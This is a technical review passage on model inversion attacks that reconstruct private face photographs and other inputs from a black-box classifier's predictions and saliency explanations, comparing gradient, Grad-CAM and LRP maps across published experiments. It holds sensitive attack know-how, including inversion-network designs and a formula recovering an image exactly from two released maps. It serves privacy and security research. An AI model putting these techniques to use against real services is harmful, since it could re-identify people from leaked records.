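# Model inversion attacks on black-box models using surrogate models and explanations

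## The target model, the attacker and what an explanation reveals

In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct private data from the outputs of a trained machine-learning model. The data may be a photograph that somebody submitted for analysis, a face from the training images, or a row in a table about a patient or a bank customer. In the black-box form of the attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, not its internals. To compensate, the attacker can train a surrogate model that behaves like the hidden one, and can exploit the explanations that many services attach to a prediction to show which parts of the input drove it.

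Services have good reasons to release explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 articles on the conflict between privacy and explainability, lists benefits such as helping people understand decisions that went against them and giving regulators something to check. The review also describes the explanation interface as an additional attack surface, because whatever helps a user understand a prediction may help an attacker work backwards from it.

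### A face, six probabilities and a map

A camera in a classroom or car might send a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale photograph of a face to a service that predicts emotions. The service returns probabilities for six emotions and a 16-by-16 grid of scores marking the regions of the face that pushed it towards its prediction. This grid is a saliency map, an explanation that scores each pixel or region of an image for its influence on the prediction. The student or driver may want it as evidence to dispute the result. An attacker later obtains the record of this exchange, which does not include the photograph, from a breached database, an intercepted message or a social media post. The attacker then tries to reconstruct the photograph from the record to identify the person. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built and tested this case in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, using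 24,120 images of 115 people.

On a simple count, the attacker seems to have far too little information to reconstruct the photograph, which has 16,384 pixel values. The model returns six probabilities, only five of which are free to vary because they sum to one, and they describe an emotion, which does not distinguish one person from another. The saliency map adds 256 numbers, arranged spatially like the photograph.

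The emotion classifier is the target model, the deployed model whose outputs the attacker exploits. The photograph is the query input, the record a user submits to the target for a prediction, and it need not be in the training set. The attacker has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or its gradients (the derivatives of an output with respect to a pixel or a parameter). They also hold auxiliary data that is similar to the private data but separate from it, here other photographs of faces. Zhao and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the target on one half and gave the other to the attacker. This split favours the attacker because both halves of the emotion data come from the same laboratory recordings.

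With these resources the attacker builds an inversion model, a network trained to map the target's outputs back to the input that produced them. The attacker submits each auxiliary photograph $x$ to the target $f$, stores the answer $f(x)$ beside the photograph, and trains the inversion model $h$ to make the trip in reverse by minimising

$$\sum_x \lVert h(f(x)) - x \rVert^2 .$$

The attacker feeds a stolen record to $h$, which outputs an image of a face. A prediction-only attack uses just the six probabilities and is the baseline for measuring what explanations add. If the service also returns explanations, the attacker gives $h$ the saliency map as a second input.

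Because that formula uses squared error, the best possible $h$ returns the average of all the faces that would have produced the same output. Many faces share roughly the same six probabilities, so their average is a generic blur, and the prediction-only reconstructions that Zhao and colleagues show do look much alike from one person to the next. Extra information in the output leaves fewer candidate faces, so their average is less generic.

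A surrogate model is a model the attacker trains to behave like the target, so it maps faces to emotions, the reverse of the inversion model. The attacker can inspect the surrogate fully, and can therefore compute its gradients and its explanation for any input, called a surrogate explanation. During the attack, however, the attacker doesn't have the photograph and cannot run the surrogate on it. The attacker instead uses a reconstructed explanation, an estimate of the surrogate explanation predicted from the target's output alone. Attention transfer, which trains a network so that an internal map matches another model's saliency map, produces this estimate.

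### One photograph or one class

The emotion case is an instance inversion, in which the attacker tries to reconstruct a particular query input from the model's outputs for that input. Class inversion means producing a representative image of a training class. If the target is a face recogniser, each class is a person, and an attacker who knows only a person's name tries to obtain an image of their face.

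The attack on faces goes back to *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), who had earlier worked with others to infer genetic markers from a model that recommends warfarin doses. They trained three small face recognisers on photographs of 40 people. Starting from a blank image, they used gradient descent to find a picture that maximised the model's confidence in a chosen name. Paid workers saw each result beside five photographs and said which, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest recogniser, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and identified the person in up to 87% of the trials where a photograph of that person was present; the most reliable workers came close to 95%. The other two recognisers yielded blurrier faces and lower scores, though still at least twice what guessing would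 give. The search relied on gradients, which an attacker cannot see in a black-box model. Fredrikson and colleagues could estimate them by querying the model with slightly altered images, using about two queries per pixel. With about 10,300 pixels and 70 milliseconds per query, each step of the search would take about 24 minutes, and they estimated that a full reconstruction from either of the other two models would take 50 to 80 days. One way to avoid this delay is to use a surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can compute directly.

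Only class inversion depends on what the target retained from training. The attacker supplies a name and perhaps some general knowledge of what faces look like, so anything specific to the person must come from the target's parameters. *The Secret Revealer*, a 2020 paper on inverting face recognisers, offers a proof that a model's vulnerability to inversion increases with its predictive power, because a highly predictive model captures a strong correlation between features and labels, which the attacker exploits.

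In an instance inversion, the information comes from the query rather than the training data, and a much reduced form of it remains in the prediction and the explanation. The attack doesn't require the model to have memorised anyone, and the person in the photograph may never have appeared in the training set. Training still matters, but only because it determines which features of an input survive into the output. Zhao and colleagues found no link between the target's accuracy and the success of their attack. They attribute the contrast with *The Secret Revealer* to the attacks' different aims. So a safeguard against memorising training records does not by itself protect the service's current users.

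Class inversion has a harmless twin in research on how networks work. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what an image classifier had learned about a category such as a breed of dog. They searched for the image $x$ that maximises

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the score the network gives class $c$ and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps pixel values small. Apart from that penalty and the use of a raw score in place of a confidence, this is the search that Fredrikson and colleagues ran two years later against named people. The same 2013 paper proposed a saliency map tied to one image, and its authors drew the line themselves: the synthetic picture shows a notion of the class that the network has memorised, the map concerns a single input.

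### What the explanations contain

How much a saliency map gives away depends on how its formula uses the input. Four types recur in the work on inversion.

The input gradient is the map of Simonyan and colleagues. For a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^{\top}x + b_c$, the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

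$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

The map shows the absolute value of each derivative or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three channels at each pixel. It has the same resolution as the input, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel it belongs to:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

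Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed in *Not Just a Black Box* that this multiplication substantially improves the map. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

A toy model shows how multiplying the gradient by the input affects privacy. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) considers a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 and 10 for every investor, so a leaked gradient contains no information about the person. If someone put 1,000 into the first investment and 20 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 200, and anyone who knows the weights can recover both amounts by division. Most real image classifiers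 use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The gradient of such a network varies with the input because it depends on which units are active. The plain gradient therefore carries some information about the photograph indirectly, while gradient times input includes the pixel values as a factor.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and give each one a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ positions:

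$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU discards regions that count against the class, which probably belong to something else in the picture. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, the class activation map (CAM), which required a particular network architecture. The term CAM now often refers to the output of either method, a coarse saliency map built from a convolutional network's last feature maps.

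Each $A^k$ is a filtered copy of the photograph, so a Grad-CAM map depends on the input more directly than a plain gradient does. The weighted sum blends all the copies (512 in the emotion classifier) into one small grid and loses much of the information in them. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained 14 by 14 cells from the standard networks of the time, and Zhao and colleagues limited their emotion classifier to three convolutional layers so that the map would not shrink below 16 by 16. Their 2021 findings on Grad-CAM therefore come from small networks with relatively large maps.

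Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. It starts at the output and hands the score back through the network one layer at a time, so that the total never changes:

$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

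Neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. A neuron that supplied a third of $k$'s input receives a third of $k$'s relevance. The shares that reach the bottom layer form the saliency map.

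Zhao and colleagues class LRP, like the plain gradient, as an explanation without direct information about the input, and in their experiments LRP leaked the least of the four types. But the LRP formula does include the input, because in the bottom layer $a_i$ is the pixel itself. Ancona and colleagues also prove that ε-LRP, a common version that adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Gradient times input leaked the most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible, because Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints that several algorithms satisfy, and a different propagation rule or a different scaling of the map may explain the gap. The low leakage would then be specific to one implementation, and it would be rash to treat LRP maps in general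 as safe to release.

### How the attacker comes by an explanation

In the emotion case, the attacker steals a report that the service made for somebody else. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), compared 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found five ways an explanation reaches the attacker. Only four of the 25 studies concern inversion or the inference of hidden attributes. Most of the rest deal with copying a model or with membership inference, finding out whether a given record was in the training set.

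| Acquisition path | How the attacker gets the explanation | In the emotion service |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it in answer to the attacker's own query | The attacker uploads a face and receives a saliency map |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes or estimates it without the service's help | The service returns six probabilities, and the attacker supplies a map from a surrogate |
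| Secondary disclosure | A report made for another person leaks, or that person shares it | The attacker finds a student's report in a breached database |
| Privileged access | The attacker can see quantities available only in training or debugging | An insider reads the model's internal gradients |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model | The attacker downloads a simple decision tree that approximates the classifier |

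One attack can involve several of these paths. Zhao and colleagues train an attack model on explanations that the target returns for the attacker's own images, then apply it to a stolen report. In a variant, they derive the explanation from a surrogate. Switching off a service's explanations closes the target-released path but leaves the attacker-derived path open. Query limits do little to protect a report that an attacker already has.

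As Oksuz and colleagues point out, the term "black-box" specifies none of this. It describes what the attacker knows about the model's interior, and a service can hide every parameter while returning very informative explanations. For example, if the target is linear, a single input gradient is its complete weight vector. Oksuz and colleagues ask authors to state separately who calls the service, whose record it explains and who the adversary is. In the emotion case, these could be a school, a pupil and a thief. In many attacks on the target-released path, one party fills all three roles.

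A successful attack on a service that explains itself does not show that the explanation was to blame. The proper comparison is with the same attacker deprived of the explanation, and Oksuz and colleagues write the difference as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

The marginal leakage of an explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) method is how much the explanation $e$ adds to the success of attack $A$, as measured by $M$, when the attacker already has the prediction $o$. The attacker's auxiliary knowledge $K$ and the number of queries allowed $Q$ are held fixed. If $M$ measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign flips. Marginal leakage is easy to get wrong because new attacks tend to combine a new source of information with a better optimiser or a cleverer way of querying. Oksuz and colleagues cite a membership inference attack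 with strong headline results, but a version without explanations also improved substantially on older methods, so part of the gain had come from the querying procedure.

The formula needs care when the attacker derives the explanation. An attacker who estimates a saliency map from the prediction, using a surrogate trained on auxiliary data, has constructed $e$ from $o$ and $K$, and the service has disclosed nothing more about the query input. Any improvement in the reconstruction therefore measures how much better the attacker exploits information that was already available. This is a real risk to the user, but it is different from the risk of an explanation that leaks information.

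### Judging a reconstruction

Three measures cover most of the image experiments. Pixel error is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels of the original and the reconstruction, with pixel values usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images $a$ and $b$ within small windows, and equals 1 when they are identical:

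$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_a m_b + c_1}{m_a^2 + m_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\,s_{ab} + c_2}{s_a^2 + s_b^2 + c_2},$$

where $m$ stands for a mean pixel value, $s^2$ for a variance, $s_{ab}$ for the covariance of the two images, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. The first fraction compares brightness, the second contrast and pattern. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the correct identity or class.

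Each measure depends on choices the researchers make. Zhao and colleagues relied on two authors' judgement to set the width of the SSIM window, and used a wider window for the celebrity photographs than for the emotion dataset, so their SSIM values for the two datasets are not directly comparable. To measure attack accuracy, they trained the classifier that judged the reconstructions only on original photographs from the full dataset. Random guessing among the people in the emotion dataset would succeed about 1% of the time.

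A reconstruction can score badly on pixel error and still identify someone, because pixel error weighs every pixel equally, while some parts of a face matter more than others for recognising it. If a reconstruction is perfect except that the whole picture is too dark by 0.1, its pixel error is 0.01, but anybody would recognise the person. If the only errors are around the eyes, in a twentieth of the image where the values are off by 0.3, the pixel error is 0.0045, less than half as large, even though people look at the eyes. Blur is much like the darkening, because it changes many pixels along every edge but may leave the spacing and shape of the features intact. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about a face whose nose and chin are obscured but whose eyes or mouth survive. Workers hired by Fredrikson and colleagues matched imperfect reconstructions to photographs that had not been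 used to train the model, which is direct evidence that such reconstructions can identify people.

A reconstruction can also score well on similarity without revealing much about the person. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a high SSIM may only reflect a well-reproduced background. Prediction-only attacks tend to produce an average face, which can have a low pixel error against almost everyone in the dataset without resembling anyone in particular. For images, Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting a similarity score together with a measure of re-identification or of success in recovering the sensitive attribute.

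Attack accuracy comes closer to measuring the harm, but it assumes a short, closed list of candidates, which an attacker with a stolen record may not have. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022), which studies faces rebuilt from the numerical codes that recognition systems store, argues that measures of visual similarity assume the attacker already knows who the target is. An attacker who doesn't know would have to compare the reconstruction by eye with a huge set of photographs. In practice, such an attacker would use a facial recognition engine to find a few likely matches. The engine compares numerical features, so the attack's success depends on whether the reconstruction's features are close to those of the right person, regardless of how the picture looks to people.

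## Reconstructing an input from a prediction and the target's own explanation

An attacker who steals a record from the emotion service gets six probabilities and a saliency map. How much the map helps depends on how well the attacker can reconstruct the input from the probabilities alone. For that baseline, Zhao and colleagues used an attack that was then two years old.

### The prediction-only attack

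*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) started from the way people ran their photographs through services that score a face for beauty or age, then posted the scores for fun. It was unclear how much of the photograph those scores revealed.

Yang, Chang and Liang trained a recogniser on 64-by-64-pixel greyscale photographs of 530 people, then attacked it with only the access an ordinary user would have. The recogniser was 85.7% accurate. The attacker's auxiliary data came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. After the researchers removed the 296 celebrities who appear in both sets, 195,727 photographs remained, none of them showing any of the 530 people. The attacker trained an inversion model on these photographs and the recogniser's outputs for them, using squared error as the loss.

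The inversion model is a transposed convolutional network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, the reverse of what an ordinary convolutional network does. Each layer takes a small grid and spreads every cell over a patch of a larger grid, using weights learned in training. In the version that Zhao and colleagues built for the emotion data, the six probabilities become a 4-by-4 grid with 1,024 channels, which is then doubled in width and height five times to reach 128 by 128. The attacker trains the network once and can then reconstruct each record in a single pass.

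Yang and colleagues feed this network the logarithms of the probabilities, plus a constant, instead of the probabilities. Softmax, the last step of a classifier, converts its raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which shrinks differences that an attacker could use. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 are nearly equal, but their logarithms are far apart. So the emotion service's six probabilities, five of which can vary independently, can distinguish many more faces than six labels could, provided that the service reports enough decimal places.

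Reconstruction quality depends heavily on the auxiliary pictures. Pictures from the same source as the target's training data gave the best reconstructions, and portraits of other people did well. Photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and trucks did badly, presumably because a face recogniser's predictions for them contain little information that the inversion model can use. Access to the target's own training images is a limited advantage. An inversion model trained only on those images had an average reconstruction loss of 0.1072 on unseen faces, and adding the CelebA portraits reduced it to 0.0083. This is probably because a classifier is unusually confident about pictures it was trained on, so its predictions for them are unlike the ones an attacker will later steal.

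Longer predictions also let the attack recover more details of the particular photograph, while short ones yield a generic picture of the class. Some services return only the top few scores, so Yang and colleagues trained the inversion model on predictions cut in the same way, with the missing scores set to zero. In one example, the original photograph shows a person turned to the side. The attack produced a frontal face, recognisably the right person, from the 10 or 50 highest scores, and the side view from the 100 highest. Shortening the full list of classes had a similar effect.

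### Why the reconstructions blur

Take one pixel, say at the edge of an eyebrow. Among all the photographs that would have produced the stolen prediction, suppose the pixel is 0.2 in half of them and 0.8 in the other half. A guess $g$ then has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac12 (g-0.2)^2 + \tfrac12 (g-0.8)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $g = 0.5$, where it equals 0.09. No photograph in the group has the value 0.5 at that pixel. The network produces it anyway, because any other value costs more on average, and when the same thing happens along every hairline and jaw the result is a grey smear.

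If the network also receives a saliency map that differs between the two cases, it can output 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the error falls to zero. The map need not show the eyebrow, as long as something in it varies with the eyebrow. A map that indicates the right case only nine times in ten still helps. The best guesses are then 0.26 and 0.74, and the error is 0.0324, about a third of the error without the map.

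In general, for a pixel $x$, a prediction $o$ and an explanation $e$, the drop in the smallest achievable squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid o,e)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid o,e] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid o]\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the best guess with the map and the best guess without it. It cannot be negative, so an ideal attacker never does worse with the map than without it. A real attacker trains a network on a limited number of examples, and how much of this gain the attacker achieves depends on how the network takes the map as input.

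### Four ways to feed in the map

Zhao and colleagues compared four designs. The simplest flattens the 16-by-16 map into a row of 256 numbers, appends the six probabilities and passes all 262 values to the transposed network. This keeps every score but loses the map's layout, so the network has to learn from training examples which numbers were neighbours, such as the seventeenth, which was directly below the first.

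Another design processes the map as an image, using a small convolutional encoder. Three rounds of filtering and pooling (which replaces each block of cells with a single value) shrink the map to 2 by 2, and a last layer reduces the result to 64 numbers, which are appended to the probabilities. The filters respond to shapes in the map, such as a bright band across the eyes. But the 64 numbers are again a list without a spatial layout, so the transposed network has to reconstruct where in the image the band belongs.

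A U-Net solves this by keeping the encoder and adding bypass connections, which copy the encoder's intermediate grids to the layers of the same size in the transposed network. A feature in the upper left of the map is therefore used to reconstruct the upper left of the picture. With Grad-CAM, the bypasses stop at 16 by 16, the size of the map, and the last three doublings have none. A gradient map is as large as the photograph, so it allows bypasses at every size. The fourth design is a U-Net that also receives the flattened map at its narrowest point, which gives the network the exact scores along with their positions.

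On the emotion data, every design beat the prediction-only attack. The combination performed best, followed by the U-Net, the encoder, and flattening.

The encoder beats flattening because its output is easier to learn from. Its 64 numbers are computed from the map's 256, so they cannot contain more information about the photograph. Every rate in these experiments is therefore a lower bound on what the map reveals, and a service that tested its explanations against an attacker who flattens the map would underestimate the leak.

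### More than one map

Grad-CAM computes its map for one class at a time, so a service can return as many maps as it has classes. For example, a driver whose face the model classified as angry may want to know why it wasn't classified as sad, and a map for each emotion helps to answer that. Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker all six maps, stacked into a block of 1,536 numbers. The maps combine the same 512 feature maps with different weights, so each additional map is another measurement of the same unknowns. Grad-CAM also blanks out regions that count against a class, so a region missing from the anger map may appear in the sadness map.

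Zhao and colleagues also gave the attacker the individual feature maps that Grad-CAM combines. These are 512 grids of 16 by 16, or 131,072 numbers, eight times the number of pixels in the photograph. Developers look at such maps when they debug a network. They think it unlikely that a service would show the maps to its customers, who would struggle to interpret them, but anyone could request them through an interface that fails to block access.

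### What the map added

The experiments used three datasets. iCV-MEFED is the laboratory set of faces from the emotion case, and Zhao and colleagues attacked two targets trained on it, one that predicts the emotion and one that identifies the person. They also used 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from CelebA, at 256 by 256 pixels, with a target that identifies the person, and 70,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, at 32 by 32. The attacker trained on four-fifths of its half of each dataset and tested on the rest, which for iCV-MEFED meant about 9,650 photographs for training and 2,400 for testing. The targets had between two and four convolutional layers.

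On the emotion task, a single map raised attack accuracy to as much as 33 times the prediction-only level. Six maps raised it to 39 times that level, and the separate feature maps to 42 times. On CelebA, a single map raised it to 2.4 times the prediction-only level.

Zhao and colleagues state these ratios but show the underlying rates only in charts. The emotion rates can still be estimated from the ratios. No rate can exceed 100%, so if the three ratios share a baseline, a factor of 42 puts that baseline below 2.4%. The prediction-only attack was therefore close to the 1% expected from random guessing, and adding a single map raised the success rate to between roughly 30% and 79%. Even 30% is a serious leak from a service that isn't meant to identify people. Going from six maps to 512 feature maps multiplied the amount of data by 85 but the success rate by less than 1.1, which suggests that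 the six maps already held most of the information the judging classifier could use.

The ratios of 33 and 2.4 differ largely because of their denominators. Six emotion scores contain almost nothing about identity, so nearly all of the attack's success has to come from the map. The map adds less to a thousand identity scores, which already contain a good deal of that information. Ratios like these are a poor guide to which service is more dangerous.

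*Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations* (2022), by another group, Jeong, Lee and colleagues, reports the attack's rates for CelebA, having repeated the attack as the baseline for a defence. The group used the combined U-Net design, shrank the CelebA photographs to 128 by 128 pixels, and added two collections of object photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet-100 (a hundred classes). The table gives the average attack accuracy over five runs of each attack without any defence, followed by SSIM.

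| Collection (classes) | Prediction only | With gradient | With Grad-CAM | With LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (1,000) | 2.2% / 0.44 | 10.0% / 0.65 | 11.0% / 0.58 | 21.5% / 0.82 |
| ImageNet-100 (100) | 3.7% / 0.34 | 12.4% / 0.39 | 6.2% / 0.35 | 26.9% / 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 29.7% / 0.17 | 37.7% / 0.29 | 39.5% / 0.33 | 66.5% / 0.89 |
| MNIST (10) | 97.5% / 0.55 | 98.5% / 0.91 | 98.7% / 0.96 | 98.7% / 0.98 |

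Grad-CAM explanations raised the attack's success rate fivefold on CelebA, compared with the 2.4-fold increase that Zhao and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different image sizes and different classifiers to judge the reconstructions. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the low prediction-only rate. If that rate had been 4.6% instead of 2.2%, the increase would have been 2.4-fold. The absolute rates are easier to interpret. A small classifier picked the right person out of a thousand for about one reconstruction in nine with Grad-CAM and more than one in five with LRP, against one in 46 with the prediction alone. This classifier has the same architecture as the target and was trained on the same photographs, about 15 per person, so its own mistakes lower these rates. A better face recogniser might identify more people from the same reconstructions.

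The attack works almost as well when the attacker has not trained on photographs of the victims. The original data split puts the same people in both halves, because a target that names people could not otherwise be tested on the attacker's half. The attacker therefore trains on other photographs of the people under attack, and the inversion model might succeed by recalling a face it has already seen. Jeong and colleagues largely addressed this concern by training the attacker on FaceScrub, the collection that Yang and colleagues had used for their target, after removing everyone who also appears in CelebA. Accuracy was 9.7% with gradients, 10.1% with Grad-CAM and 20.9% with LRP, against 1.7% from predictions alone. The attacker still needs a large stock of similar portraits.

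Jeong and colleagues also trained eight classifiers to detect attributes such as a hat, earrings, lipstick, a goatee or an open mouth, and ran them on the reconstructions. The average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, was 0.77 when the attacker had explanations and about 0.3 when the attacker had only predictions. Hats and open mouths vary between photographs of the same person, and an attack that returned a standard portrait of the right celebrity would miss them. The attribute scores are therefore good evidence that the explanation map leaks information about the particular photograph.

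### Which photographs come back best

Some faces in the emotion data were easier to reconstruct than others, and Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to look for what the easy cases had in common. One factor was relevance, the overlap between the region the map highlights and the face. Their pictures have a black mask around the face, and some maps highlight the mask. Reconstructions were better when the map highlighted the face rather than the mask, though the combined U-Net design often succeeded with less relevant maps too.

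Typicality, measured as the correlation between a map and the average map for the same emotion, also helped the attack. One possible explanation is that the inversion model has seen few maps like an unusual one and has little to go on, even though an unusual map should single out a photograph more sharply. Another is that an odd pose or a shadow produces both an unusual map and a face that is hard to reconstruct. The analysis is a set of correlations and cannot separate the two explanations, so it doesn't support the idea that a service would protect its users by making its maps less typical.

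The target's confidence in its prediction had a slight positive effect, while its accuracy had none. The finding on relevance is a problem for a service because a map that stays on the face is a better explanation but also reveals more about the input.

### Ranking the types of map

On the emotion task, Zhao and colleagues found that LRP helped the attacker least, followed by the gradient, then Grad-CAM, and that gradient times input helped most. The order was the same for all four input designs, so it does not depend on one choice of network. They attribute the order to how directly each formula uses the pixel values.

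The ranking of gradient and Grad-CAM did not hold on other datasets. Jeong and colleagues found that Grad-CAM does better by both measures on the digits and on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, the gradient gives the better likeness, but attack accuracy differs by less than a point. On ImageNet-100, the gradient gives twice the accuracy of Grad-CAM.

The coarseness of the Grad-CAM map may explain the pattern. If pooling follows every convolutional layer, as it does in the networks of Zhao and colleagues, one cell of the map covers 16 pixels of a digit or CIFAR-10 image, 64 pixels of a CelebA image and 256 pixels of an ImageNet-100 image. The gain in SSIM from adding Grad-CAM to the predictions falls in the same order, from 0.41 on the digits to 0.17 on CIFAR-10, 0.14 on CelebA and less than 0.01 on ImageNet-100. The gradient map has one score per pixel on all four datasets. The datasets also differ in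 other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test, but the explanation is consistent with both papers.

Oksuz and colleagues considered a wider set of attacks and similarly concluded that the literature supports no universal ranking of explanation types by privacy risk, because the risk depends on whether the map preserves the quantity that a given attack needs. They cite a membership-inference study in which LRP generally leaked less than raw gradients. An attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the training set uses statistics such as the spread of the scores, and a map that reveals little through those statistics can still contain a lot of image detail.

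### The disagreement over LRP

The two papers disagree about LRP, and no such adjustment reconciles them. Zhao and colleagues ranked it last among the explanation types they tested. Jeong and colleagues found that it gave the closest reconstructions on all four datasets, usually by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, it raised SSIM from 0.17 to 0.89, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM.

The name covers several rules for sharing out relevance, and some of them copy the picture into the map. Suppose a neuron just above the pixels has a relevance of 1 to distribute. It receives two pixels, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, through equal weights. The proportional rule gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which is the picture itself. A different rule for the bottom layer, known as the $w^2$ rule, divides the relevance by squared weights alone:

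$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{w_{ik}^2}{\sum_h w_{hk}^2}.$$

It gives each pixel 0.5, whatever the picture looks like. Both rules count as LRP.

If Jeong and colleagues used the proportional rule or a close relative such as ε-LRP, their maps were equivalent, or nearly so, to gradient times input, and their result agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues, who ranked that type first. The size of the leak also suggests that they used such a rule, since it is hard to see how a network could rebuild CIFAR-10 pictures to an SSIM of 0.89 from a map in which pixel values play no direct part. Zhao and colleagues claim that LRP holds no direct information about the input, which would be true of something like the $w^2$ rule, but they do not name the rule they used. Their survey of methods leaves the study of LRP to later work, although their experiments include it.

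Scaling may also explain the difference. The scores in an LRP map add up to the class score, so the average over 16,384 pixels is a tiny fraction of that score. An inversion network that receives such small numbers unscaled may learn to ignore them, while the same map stretched to run from 0 to 1, as software often does for display, would be easy to use. A difference between the tasks is a less plausible explanation, because although Zhao and colleagues ranked the types only on emotions, the other group's LRP figures are high for both faces and objects.

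The choice of rule seems the most likely cause, though neither set of results proves it. A small experiment would settle this by comparing several LRP rules, with and without rescaling, under the same attack on the same target. Until someone runs it, a service that uses LRP should find out which rule its software applies at the bottom layer.

### Why the digits score 97.5% without a map

On MNIST the attacker reached 97.5% from predictions alone, but this result is close to meaningless because the prediction already gives the digit. The classes are the ten digits, and even small networks classify them almost perfectly. The one that Yang and colleagues trained was right 99.6% of the time. The inversion model therefore succeeds if it just draws a typical seven whenever the prediction is seven.

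Reconstructions from predictions alone had an SSIM of 0.55, because they showed a typical seven, for example, rather than the one the person wrote. Adding an explanation map raised SSIM to between 0.91 and 0.98 but changed attack accuracy by only about one point. The map let the attack recover the handwriting, which attack accuracy does not capture. Zhao and colleagues present MNIST as a stand-in for handwriting biometrics, where the private fact is who wrote the digit. Their labels record the digit and not the writer, so attack accuracy on MNIST does not measure that risk.

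The same caution applies, more mildly, to every experiment in which the target's task and the attacker's goal coincide. An attacker who steals a record from a face recogniser can read the predicted name from the highest score without reconstructing the image. In that case, inversion adds the person's appearance in the photograph. The emotion task is the cleaner test of re-identification because its predictions don't explicitly identify the person.

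### Larger models

All of these targets are small even by 2021 standards. The ImageNet-100 experiment comes closest to using realistic images, but its target has only four convolutional layers. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and included four on inversion. Only the study by Zhao and colleagues works on images; the other three reconstruct or infer table entries.

VGG, a family of image classifiers from 2014, turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 14-by-14 map, so each cell covers 256 pixels. The maps were equally coarse on ImageNet-100, where Grad-CAM raised attack accuracy from 3.7% to 6.2% and left the likeness almost unchanged. Many other networks, including the widely used ResNet family, end in a 7-by-7 grid, with over a thousand pixels per cell. A single Grad-CAM map from a model with such a coarse grid probably reveals much less than the 33-fold figure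 suggests. This is an extrapolation from one experiment, and it does not extend to a service that releases the separate feature maps.

Depth offers no such protection for maps with a score at every pixel. Gradients, gradient times input and most forms of LRP keep the full resolution of the photograph however many layers lie above it. A larger network may well have more erratic gradients, which would make a single map harder to invert. But a service that returns both the gradient and gradient times input for the same photograph gives the attacker

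$$x_i = R_i \Big/ \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

at every pixel where the gradient is not zero. Apart from rounding, that is the photograph, and the attacker needs neither an inversion model nor auxiliary data to compute it.

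## Training a surrogate that imitates the target

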